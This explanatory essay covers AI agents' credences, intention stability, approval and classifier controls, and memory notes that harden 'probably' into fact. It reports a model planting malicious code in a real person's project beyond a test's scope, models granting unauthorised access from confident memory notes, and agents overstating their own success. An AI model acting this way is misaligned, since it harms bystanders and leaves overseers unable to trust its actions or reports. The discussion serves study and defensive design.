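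Rewriting is also a weak point of conformal filters, because their last step merges the surviving claims into a text. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that this step neither adds nor removes a claim. If the merging step changes "may have caused" to "caused", the report contains a claim that the filter never scored. The outage agent should therefore store each credence in a separate field and check the finished text against those fields.

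## Holding to a decision while the evidence changes

The outage agent's credences can change several times before it finishes a repair. Suppose it has narrowed the cause to two database faults, B1 and B2, each with its own 20-minute repair. Its credence in B1 is 0.55, so it starts repairing B1. Every few minutes a new log entry moves this credence a little above or below 0.5. If the agent always works on the more likely fault, and has to undo a half-finished repair before it starts the other, it may never complete either.

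An agent that never reconsiders has the opposite problem. If a test rules out B1 after two minutes, the agent still spends another 18 minutes on a repair that can't work.

Recalculating doesn't have to cause dithering, because a calculation that counts the remaining work already produces some persistence. Suppose the agent can leave a repair half done and return to it later. After 15 minutes' work on B1, its credence in B1 falls to 0.45. Finishing this repair first takes five minutes, plus another 20 in the 55% of cases where the cause is B2, or 16 minutes on average. Switching takes 20 minutes, plus another five in 45% of cases, or about 22 on average. The agent should therefore finish the repair for B1, even though B1 is now the less likely fault, and switch only if its credence in B1 falls below 0.20.

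Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent that needs six minutes to compare its options, and starts again whenever important news arrives, will never act if the news comes every five minutes.

### Intentions as parts of plans

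In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons to form intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation uses time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions, which is easier if they settle some things early.

Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it doesn't include a way of getting to the airport. The plan gives him a problem to solve and rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he only has to weigh speed and convenience against cost. Similarly, once the outage agent has decided to restore last night's backup, it has to work out how, but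 it can ignore any option that requires the database to stay online.

An intention must resist reconsideration to be useful in this way. This stability differs from Leitgeb's, which concerns how far new evidence can lower a claim's probability. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, based on the agent's current beliefs and with no special authority if they turn out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the drawbacks of reconsidering. Other plans may depend on the intention, so dropping it can mean revising them too.

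When new information arrives, reconsidering an intention might leave it unchanged, lead to a change that is worth the effort of reconsidering, or lead to one that isn't. Suppose the outage agent hears of a repair method that would save three minutes, but comparing it with the current method would take five. The agent would switch if it compared them, but it does better not to. Bratman concludes that it is often reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned after reconsidering it.

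An agent can't weigh whether to reconsider a decision every time, because that is itself deliberation. Bratman says people mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider, and he judges a habit by its expected long-term effects. He holds that if the habit is good enough, following it in a particular case is reasonable too. To address the objection that this is rule worship, he limits how far a good habit can justify a person's bad choice. He conjectures that a designer of artificial planners may not need this limit.

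### Why intentions have to fit together

Bratman's norms for intentions include consistency, stability and what the *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls agglomerativity. This last norm requires an agent's separate intentions to fit into one larger plan. A reviewer of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* similarly says that plans must be "coexecutable".

Threshold belief has no such requirement. The outage agent can accept "not B1" and the four other claims without accepting their conjunction. But suppose it intends to restore the backup, which requires the database to be offline, and to run a check, which requires it to be online, both between noon and one o'clock. Each plan is sensible and could succeed alone, but they can't both succeed. Plans can conflict this way because one can take the time or equipment that another needs, whereas a false belief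 doesn't make the agent's other beliefs false.

The norm requires only that the plans could all succeed, not that they probably will. Bratman and colleagues require, roughly, that the agent could carry out all its plans in a world where its beliefs are true. An agent with threshold beliefs can fail this requirement even when each plan is likely to succeed. Suppose it has 28 independent plans, each with a 0.95 chance of success. The chance that they all succeed is about 0.24, so the agent's credence that at least one will fail is about 0.76, which passes the 0.75 threshold for belief. The plans can't all succeed in a world where that belief is true, so the agent would have to give up a plan, although it has no reason to doubt any particular one.

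This is the preface paradox again, with plans in place of claims. The agent can avoid it by checking its plans against the facts that determine whether they conflict, such as when the database is available, and excluding from that check its general expectation that something will go wrong.

### When to reopen a decision

Bratman and colleagues describe an architecture for an agent that mostly sticks to its plans but can reopen them:

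1. An option comes up, either as a way of carrying out an existing plan or because the environment has changed.
2. A filter checks whether the option is compatible with the agent's plans. If it is, the agent considers it.
3. If it isn't, a second mechanism, the filter override, checks whether the option meets certain preset conditions. If it does, the agent weighs it against the plan. Otherwise the agent ignores it.

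The override needs to be sensitive enough to catch important changes, but not so sensitive that the plans no longer save the agent any deliberation. The outage agent's override might respond to a warning of data loss, or to a test that rules out the fault under repair, but not to a log entry that changes a credence by a few points.

Bratman and colleagues left the override's conditions for later researchers to specify. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* argues that the detailed proposals since then have been either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. The override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani infers that the override can't predict the outcome of deliberation perfectly, because a perfect predictor that took less computation would make deliberation unnecessary.

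Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider a decision when an incompatible option is valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Suppose someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then one of her favourite artists announces a concert near Washington on the same date. She recognises the artist's name at once, but comparing refunds and train tickets would take longer. The name is reason enough to reconsider, though she may still decide to go to New York. Cariani distinguishes this reconsideration from revision, the later work of cancelling the hotel and changing any other plans that depended on the trip.

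A rule of this kind can miss the best overall option if that option is fairly good in every respect but outstanding in none. It could also miss a serious threat that isn't revealed by any signal that is easy to check. The designer therefore has to choose signals that cover the dangers that matter most.

### Rules for giving up a goal

An override determines when an agent reconsiders its plans, but not what would justify giving one up. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque base their analysis of intention on the persistent goal, which an agent keeps until a condition for dropping it holds. An agent with what they call fanatical commitment keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't. An agent with relativized commitment may also drop the goal when other specified conditions hold, for example when the person who asked for a repair no longer wants it.

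Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intentions as a separate kind of state. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. In their logic, each world the agent considers possible is a tree of futures whose branches represent the agent's choices. The agent believes whatever is true in all these worlds. Its goals pick out the futures it wants, and its intentions pick out those it has chosen to pursue.

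Rao and Georgeff define three strategies of commitment. The table applies them to an outage agent that intends to restore a backup.

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until it … | The backup proves unusable | The company no longer wants the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes it has succeeded | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | believes it has succeeded, or stops believing it can | Stops | Continues |
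| Open-minded | believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops when the backup proves unusable because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. They also describe a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means. Such an agent may change its goals, but it won't look for a better method once it has chosen one.

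Under another of their axioms, an agent eventually gives up every intention. A blind agent gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded, so Rao and Georgeff can prove that it will eventually believe this. If the backup is unusable, though, that belief will be false. An agent whose beliefs are always true will succeed, but they admit that real agents find this condition hard to meet. They also note that the proof never uses the axiom that intentions lead to action, so it would hold even for an agent that never acted on its intentions.

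In this logic, intentions don't extend to side effects. An agent may intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. Likewise, the outage agent may intend to restore last night's backup, and know that this will delete today's orders, without intending to delete them. If an engineer rescues the orders, no part of the agent's plan has failed.

The strategies also don't account for credences. A single-minded agent stops believing that a repair can work as soon as it considers possible a single world where the repair can't succeed. If every world with a probability above 0 counted as possible, the agent would abandon nearly everything at once. The designer therefore has to specify which possibilities the agent may ignore. A 0.75 threshold can't do this by itself, because beliefs in this logic are closed under conjunction and claims accepted by threshold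 are not. The odds rule or Levi's rule would fit better, because each produces a list of possibilities that the agent still takes seriously.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by reaching holes before they disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

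The same pattern appears in a simple calculation. Suppose a repair has ten one-minute steps, and each step carries a fixed chance that events make the whole repair useless. The agent can find this out only by checking, which takes half a minute, and if the repair has become useless, it has to begin a new ten-step repair. The table shows the average number of minutes the agent needs to complete a repair that is still useful.

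| When the agent checks | 1% chance per step | 10% chance per step | 20% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 15.9 | 28.0 | 62.3 |
| After every five steps | 11.9 | 25.1 | 68.0 |
| Only at the end | 11.6 | 30.1 | 97.8 |
| Never, but a free alert reports any change | 10.6 | 18.7 | 41.6 |

The best interval also depends on how long a check takes. If each check took two minutes and the chance per step were 10%, the agent would need 56 minutes if it checked after every step, but 34 if it checked at the end.

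A reliable alert does better than any fixed schedule because the agent reconsiders only when it has a reason to. A good filter override would work like this. An alert that missed half the changes would be much less useful, and the agent would also need occasional checks.

### When a language model settles on an action

A language-model agent may not have a separate component for intentions, so researchers have to infer when it has settled on an action. In the study discussed earlier of gpt-oss-20b in a grid of walls, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning before a move. Each time, they made it choose up, down, left or right immediately and recorded the probability of each answer. They defined commitment as the earliest of these points after which the model's preferred move never changed.

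Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move settled at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after changing six times on average. The probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. For 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could also identify where the model's written reasoning committed to a move. The preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

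This definition works only in hindsight. Even when the preferred move had a probability above 0.9, the preference still had a 9% chance of changing at least once more. A program that stopped the reasoning at that point would save computation but would sometimes miss a later change in the preferred move.

Whether that would matter depends on whether changing the preferred move improves the decision. In a smaller set of 46 decisions, changes helped only slightly more often than they hurt. The preferred move changed 682 times, going from a worse move to one of the best moves 182 times and in the opposite direction 161 times. In the other 339 changes, the new move was no better or worse by this measure.

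During these decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with any of these answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes for the worse, all six answers were correct both before and after. The model's preferences therefore seem to shift for reasons other than corrected beliefs about its surroundings. However, none of the questions was about the route, so the model's estimate of which way was shorter could have changed without affecting any answer.

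Okcu and colleagues could often change the model's preferred move by adding one sentence to its reasoning, which said that the grid had been rechecked and the second-choice move was correct. When the move the model would finally have made had a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer than 10% of cases. The added sentence gave no evidence for its claim, so an intention in Bratman's sense should resist it, although a model may have some reason to trust what looks like its own earlier check.

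Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random pattern of equal strength. Yet a probe at the same place could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Other edits might work better, so the model may still use this activity.

### What the belief-action gap measures

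The belief-action gap, the loss reported earlier for this study, is the difference in expected value between the best move under the model's decoded beliefs and the move it made. Probes decoded the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and a second model inferred the values from the first model's moves.

In an invented example from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so an agent that moves right expects 1.48 less than it could by moving up. If it could learn its position before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34, so perfect information is worth another 1.39. Its total loss compared with an agent that knows its position is therefore 2.87.

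The table shows the averages over 3,194 decisions. For the first column, the model had to choose without reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by 43% but the total loss by only 15%, because the decoded beliefs became less certain.

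The probes may exaggerate this loss of certainty. In situations not seen in training, they identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Random guessing among the 39 open cells would be right about 2.6% of the time, so the probes did find some information. But the drop may have occurred because the position was harder to read from the activity at the end of the reasoning, rather than because the model had become less sure of it. The model that inferred values was also weak. It predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, from only four options.

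Vaguer beliefs may also shrink the gap by themselves. If a probe spreads its probability over many positions, a move that is good in some will be bad in others, so the expected values of the four moves tend to move closer together. Consistent with this, in situations new to the probes, the decoded beliefs were much vaguer and the gap was already down to 0.316 before any reasoning. Some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore come from the measurement.

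Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that the model had information it didn't use. In a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues trained the value model on the same internal activity twice, once with the agent's moves and once with the best moves. It predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves but 96.0% of the best ones. The activity therefore contained enough information to pick out a good move, even though the agent often made a different one.

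### Does early settling lead to mistakes?

An agent that settles early may have found the answer. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for a sign of settling that researchers could measure before an agent finishes. Their agent used Llama-3.1-70B to answer questions from HotpotQA, many of which require several searches. At each step it wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result. It attempted each of 100 questions ten times, with some randomness in its choices.

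The study defines representational commitment as the average similarity of the model's internal activity at the same step across the ten runs. It compares this with how much the number of steps varied between runs, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the average. If the runs for a question average ten steps with a standard deviation of two, the variation is 0.2.

Questions with more similar activity at step 4 had less variation, with a correlation of −0.35. The strongest step-4 correlations in two other models were also negative, at −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at step 3. Mehta and Datta chose these peaks after looking at many layers and steps, which tends to exaggerate them, though the original −0.35 passed a correction for this.

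The measure has two serious limits. On HotpotQA, the correlation was −0.57 for easy questions and −0.02 for hard ones, where a warning would be most useful. Much of the link also seems to come from shared evidence. The similarity of the texts the runs had read predicted the variation better (−0.63) than internal activity did, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for that similarity, internal activity added no significant predictive power. Three runs of the outage agent could likewise look settled because they had all read the same misleading log.

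Settling did not predict correctness. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions that the agent mostly got right and 0.932 for questions where it consistently gave the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Probes of the internal activity in single runs couldn't identify correct answers either. A monitor that compared three unfinished runs of a question predicted whether the full set of runs would vary a lot, with an AUROC of 0.81. The monitor could therefore help decide which questions need more runs or evidence, but not which answers to trust.

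Despite the paper's title, none of this shows that the agent committed too soon. That would require evidence that the agent settled on a course before finding or using information that should have changed it. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed this, because they compared separate runs and did not track how the agent's decision changed within a single run.

They did test the effect of telling an agent to commit. After step 3, they told it to choose a strategy before continuing. For comparison, they gave some runs a neutral text of the same length and others nothing.

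| Added text | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text. Compared with no added text, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't improve in either comparison. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction as a general measure in deployed agents, because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

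## When AI agents act, ask or hand over

A working AI agent makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty many times an hour. It decides whether to call a tool, whether to ask the user or carry on, whether to save a note, and when to declare the task finished. The acceptance rules in earlier sections would base each of these decisions on a credence, but most commercial agents base them on something else.

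The table draws on the public documentation of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It also covers memory products such as mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into stored "facts" that an agent can read in later sessions.

| The agent's choice | What usually triggers it | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | The model proposes the call | The model's own judgement |
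| Request approval | The action is of a listed type or crosses a set boundary | Fixed rule, often followed by a second model's judgement |
| Ask what the user meant | The model notices a gap in the request | The model's own judgement |
| Store a fact | A model picks it out of a conversation and rewrites it | The model's own judgement |
| Pass work to another agent | The main model delegates a task, and in Claude Code's auto mode a second model checks it | Both models' judgement |
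| Declare the task finished | The model stops working | The model's own judgement |

Confidence scores appear mainly in research systems such as the robot planner KnowNo.

### Approval by type of action

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. A sandbox restricts the agent, typically to the current project with no network access, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that lets a second agent decide on requests to act outside the sandbox. If the second agent refuses, the first must find a materially safer route or ask the user.

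Claude Code's auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which it decides about an action:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids the action, or requires a prompt, that rule usually settles the matter.
2. Reading files and editing them in the working directory mostly go ahead without review.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews everything else. By default it blocks production deployments, for example, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.
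4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Neither procedure has the agent report its confidence, and even when control returns to a person depends on the number of refusals. The Codex reviewer receives tool outputs but not the main agent's private reasoning. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so that hostile text in a file can't manipulate it directly, but it therefore can't check whether the logs support a diagnosis.

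The alternative is to have a person approve each action, and people do this badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

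The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a reviewer that refused every command would have caught every harmful one. But these limitations do not easily explain the decline over a session, which means that each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

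Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, but they suggest that people pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. Reviewing a whole plan also lets a person notice when steps that are acceptable individually are too risky together.

### When the request is unclear

Approval rules don't help an agent that has misunderstood its task. If an engineer writes "restore the backup" and there are three backups, the outage agent may know how to restore each one but not which one she wants. A single confidence score can't show whether the instructions are unclear or the task is hard.

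In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore asked agents for two numbers at every step. *Action confidence* is how likely the next action is to make progress, given the agent's current understanding of the task. *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Matsnev prompted the agent to write down its request uncertainty, with a reason, before choosing an action, and to ask for clarification if the number was at least 0.5.

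Matsnev compared this with two simpler prompts, ReAct+UE and Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM). In both, the agent gives one confidence score with an explanation after each action, but it sees its earlier scores only in UAM. Both prompts included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous, but neither required a separate number.

The tests of clarification used two simulated environments, an online shop called WebShop and a set of household chores called ALFWorld. In half the requests, Matsnev left out details such as the colour of a shirt or the place where a mug should go. An agent that asked about a missing detail received the full request. Five models attempted 100 tasks with each prompt in each environment.

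The main measure, F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, and recall is the share of incomplete requests about which it asked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows averages over the five models. The last column also includes three standard benchmarks in which Matsnev hadn't removed any details.

| Prompt | F1, WebShop | F1, ALFWorld | Tasks completed, all five benchmarks |
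|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 0.39 | 28.6% |
| UAM | 0.21 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 | 27.0% |

The separate number clearly helped agents decide when to ask, but the results are less impressive in absolute terms. An agent that asked about every request would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The new prompt only matches that F1 on ALFWorld and falls below it on WebShop. On average, agents using the new prompt were right about whether to ask 68% of the time on ALFWorld but 49% on WebShop, about the same as tossing a coin.

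Some of the simpler prompts did much worse than chance. With UAM, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked for clarification on about 18% of the incomplete WebShop requests and, judging by its precision, on roughly 86% of the complete ones.

Asking more accurately didn't lead to more completed tasks. The average completion rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, which Matsnev attributes to the longer prompt making the agent spend its reasoning on whether the request is clear. Each task was attempted only once, so a difference this small could be noise, but some individual drops were large. On simulated websites, GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 32.1% with ReAct+UE to 19.2% with the new prompt.

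The choice of threshold mattered less than having the number. On ALFWorld, the average F1 was 0.71 with a threshold of 0.25, 0.68 with 0.5 and 0.50 with 0.75. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Asking a question, like running a test, is worthwhile only if the answer could improve the agent's choice enough to justify the interruption. The outage agent should ask which backup to restore even if it is fairly sure, but it shouldn't wake an engineer to ask which font to use in the incident report.

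### Predicting success and declaring it

An agent that declares a repair finished has accepted the claim that the repair worked. Rules about types of action don't cover that claim, so the agent has to judge its own success. In recent tests, agents were overconfident in this judgment.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started a task and, in software tasks, again after each tool call. It also gave models the chance to learn from their earlier successes and failures. Many didn't, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and then made better decisions about which tasks to attempt when failure carried a penalty.

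It isn't clear that agents judge their own success better after an attempt than before it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. They first expected almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their final judgements were more accurate than their forecasts but also more confident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy still ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), by contrast, found that estimates made before an attempt separated successes from failures better than ordinary reviews made afterwards. An adversarial prompt produced the best-calibrated estimates.

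The kind of evidence available may explain the difference. An agent that has moved a mug can look at the desk to check that it moved. But an agent reviewing a proposed solution may have little evidence beyond the solution itself, which it may be inclined to trust because the solution resembles the agent's own reasoning.

Agents are better at recognising hard tasks than at recognising failed attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this on ALFWorld with two Qwen2.5 agents that had no special training in prediction. The agents' confidence separated successes from failures with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.74 when the attempts came from different tasks, but only 0.65 for both agents when they came from the same task. Counting the steps taken so far separated same-task attempts better than confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.68, because long attempts tend to fail.

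Matsnev found the same confusion between confidence and length. The geometric mean of GPT-5.1's stated confidences predicted failure on ALFWorld with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing the confidences with random numbers still gave 0.92 to 0.94, so the score mostly measured how long the agent had been running.

Before declaring a repair finished, the outage agent has to determine whether this particular attempt worked. Knowing how difficult database repairs generally are isn't enough, but the agent can load the website to check instead of relying on introspection.

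### From "probably A" to "A"

Suppose a diagnosis agent has a credence of 0.60 that a faulty release caused an outage, and notes that the release "probably" caused it. A memory program shortens this to "the release caused the outage". A repair agent later reads the note and treats the cause as certain. It may then delete the customer records written by the release, even though a credence of 0.60 doesn't justify deleting them.

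The shortened note also makes the mistake harder to correct. If the repair agent undoes the release and the site stays down, it would check the database next if it had the original credences, but with only "A" in memory it may decide that the undo command failed and run it again. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes the general problem using an agent that stores "API X failed" after it fails to connect to another program. The agent is then less likely to try the connection again, so it misses the evidence that would contradict the note. The paper proposes storing several hypotheses with their uncertainty and showing the agent all of them when it decides.

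*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how models act on such notes. Each of five models controlled access to a computer system. The user, Alice, had permission only to view files, but the model's memory contained a note that she was an administrator. When the note was worded as a fact, every model granted unauthorised access on 81% of requests. When it was worded as "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models never did so, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 each did so on 40% of requests, and Llama 3.1 on 24%. The source of the claim mattered much less than the wording.

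The memory products removed the wording that protected the system. When given a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, mem0 and LangMem both stored the promotion as a confident fact every time. A simple store that kept the original sentence never did. This can cause harm without an attacker. In another test, Alice had really been promoted but had lost the promotion in a session that the memory program never processed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made unauthorised grants on 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

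Notes can lose the information about how well supported a claim was, and how often this happens depends on the material. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier finding that it happened in 55% of notes based on hearsay in conversation and 7% of notes based on business email.

Kwon also tested three remedies:

- *An "unverified" label.* With this label on a note from mem0, models still made unauthorised grants on 28 to 52% of requests, down from 72% without it.
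- *An instruction not to trust the note.* The models referred every request to a person, even when the note was correct.
- *A second source.* When three of the models could also consult a reliable staff directory, they made the right decision every time.

The first result raises a problem for the advice to keep each credence in a separate field. *Explicit, Not Longer* starts from the hypothesis that a program that shortens text will drop "reportedly" as phrasing but keep a labelled field as content. But even if the field survives, the next agent may ignore it and rely on the confident sentence beside it. In Kwon's tests, hedging the sentence worked better than attaching a label to an unhedged one. So the outage agent should store 0.60 in the field and keep "probably" in the sentence. Kwon's scenarios were small and artificial, and none of the models tested is among today's strongest, so newer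 models may respond more to labels.

Losses can build up as findings pass between agents. Suppose a second agent reads "A" and concludes that the payment module is at fault, with a credence of 0.9 given A. A third agent concludes that one particular change broke the module, with a credence of 0.9 given the second agent's conclusion. The third agent reports 0.9, but with a credence of 0.60 in A, the credence in the whole chain is 0.60 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49.

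An engineer can also mistake copies of a note for confirmation. If two agents read the same note and each reports that the release was the cause, she may treat the reports as independent. Suppose she thinks each report is four times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Her credence would rise from 0.60 to 0.96, enough to justify deleting the records, even though the reports add no new evidence.

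In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews a delegated task before a subagent starts and each action as the subagent works. When the subagent returns, the classifier reviews its full history of actions and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong. The classifier checks only for dangerous actions, so the agents themselves have to judge whether the subagent had good grounds for its diagnosis.

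Agents can lose track of instructions as well as doubts. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to upload code, but only by rereading the conversation to find that instruction. Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation, and advises users who need a guarantee to write a permanent rule.

Memory systems can also estimate uncertainty about whether an item will be useful, when what matters here is whether it is true. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) treats each decision to store something as a choice with an estimated utility and an uncertainty about whether the item will be useful later. The note "The release caused the outage" would be very useful, but it has a 40% chance of being false.

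### Confidence or reversibility

A confidence trigger depends on how likely the agent is to be right, and a reversibility rule depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Applying the threshold for action, L/(G + L), requires both pieces of information. But when the agent's confidence is unreliable, a rule based on reversibility alone can do better than one based on confidence alone.

Suppose the outage agent may act whenever it states a confidence of at least 0.95. If it correctly states 0.60, it will wait for permission even to undo the release. If it overstates its confidence as 0.97, it will delete the customer records. An agent that takes reversible actions on its own and asks before taking any others would undo the release and would not delete the records without permission, whatever confidence it stated.

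The example makes the rule look better than it is, because the reversible action in it also does little harm. Restarting the main database is reversible, but it interrupts every customer's order. A mistyped status message can't be unsent, but it does little harm. Rules based on broad categories can also block the right action. Claude Code's classifier would probably treat undoing a release as a production deployment and block it by default, though it may be the best thing to do. And a rule that ignores evidence will interrupt the engineer even when the agent has excellent grounds for acting, which uses up some of the attention she needs for the dangerous cases.

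Another weakness of confidence triggers is that they assume an agent's actions follow its beliefs. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in a simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But it didn't attack any less often, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every sample.

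The model may have known the attack was harmful and carried on anyway. Or its answer to a direct question may not have expressed the belief it acted on during the task, since it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Under either explanation, the information corrected the model's answers but not its actions. An explicit instruction worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

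A sandbox without internet access would have prevented the original attack whichever explanation is right. Credences are still useful within such limits. The outage agent can use them to decide which reversible repair to try first, and when it asks an engineer for permission to delete the records, it can tell her that the release is only 60% likely to be the cause.
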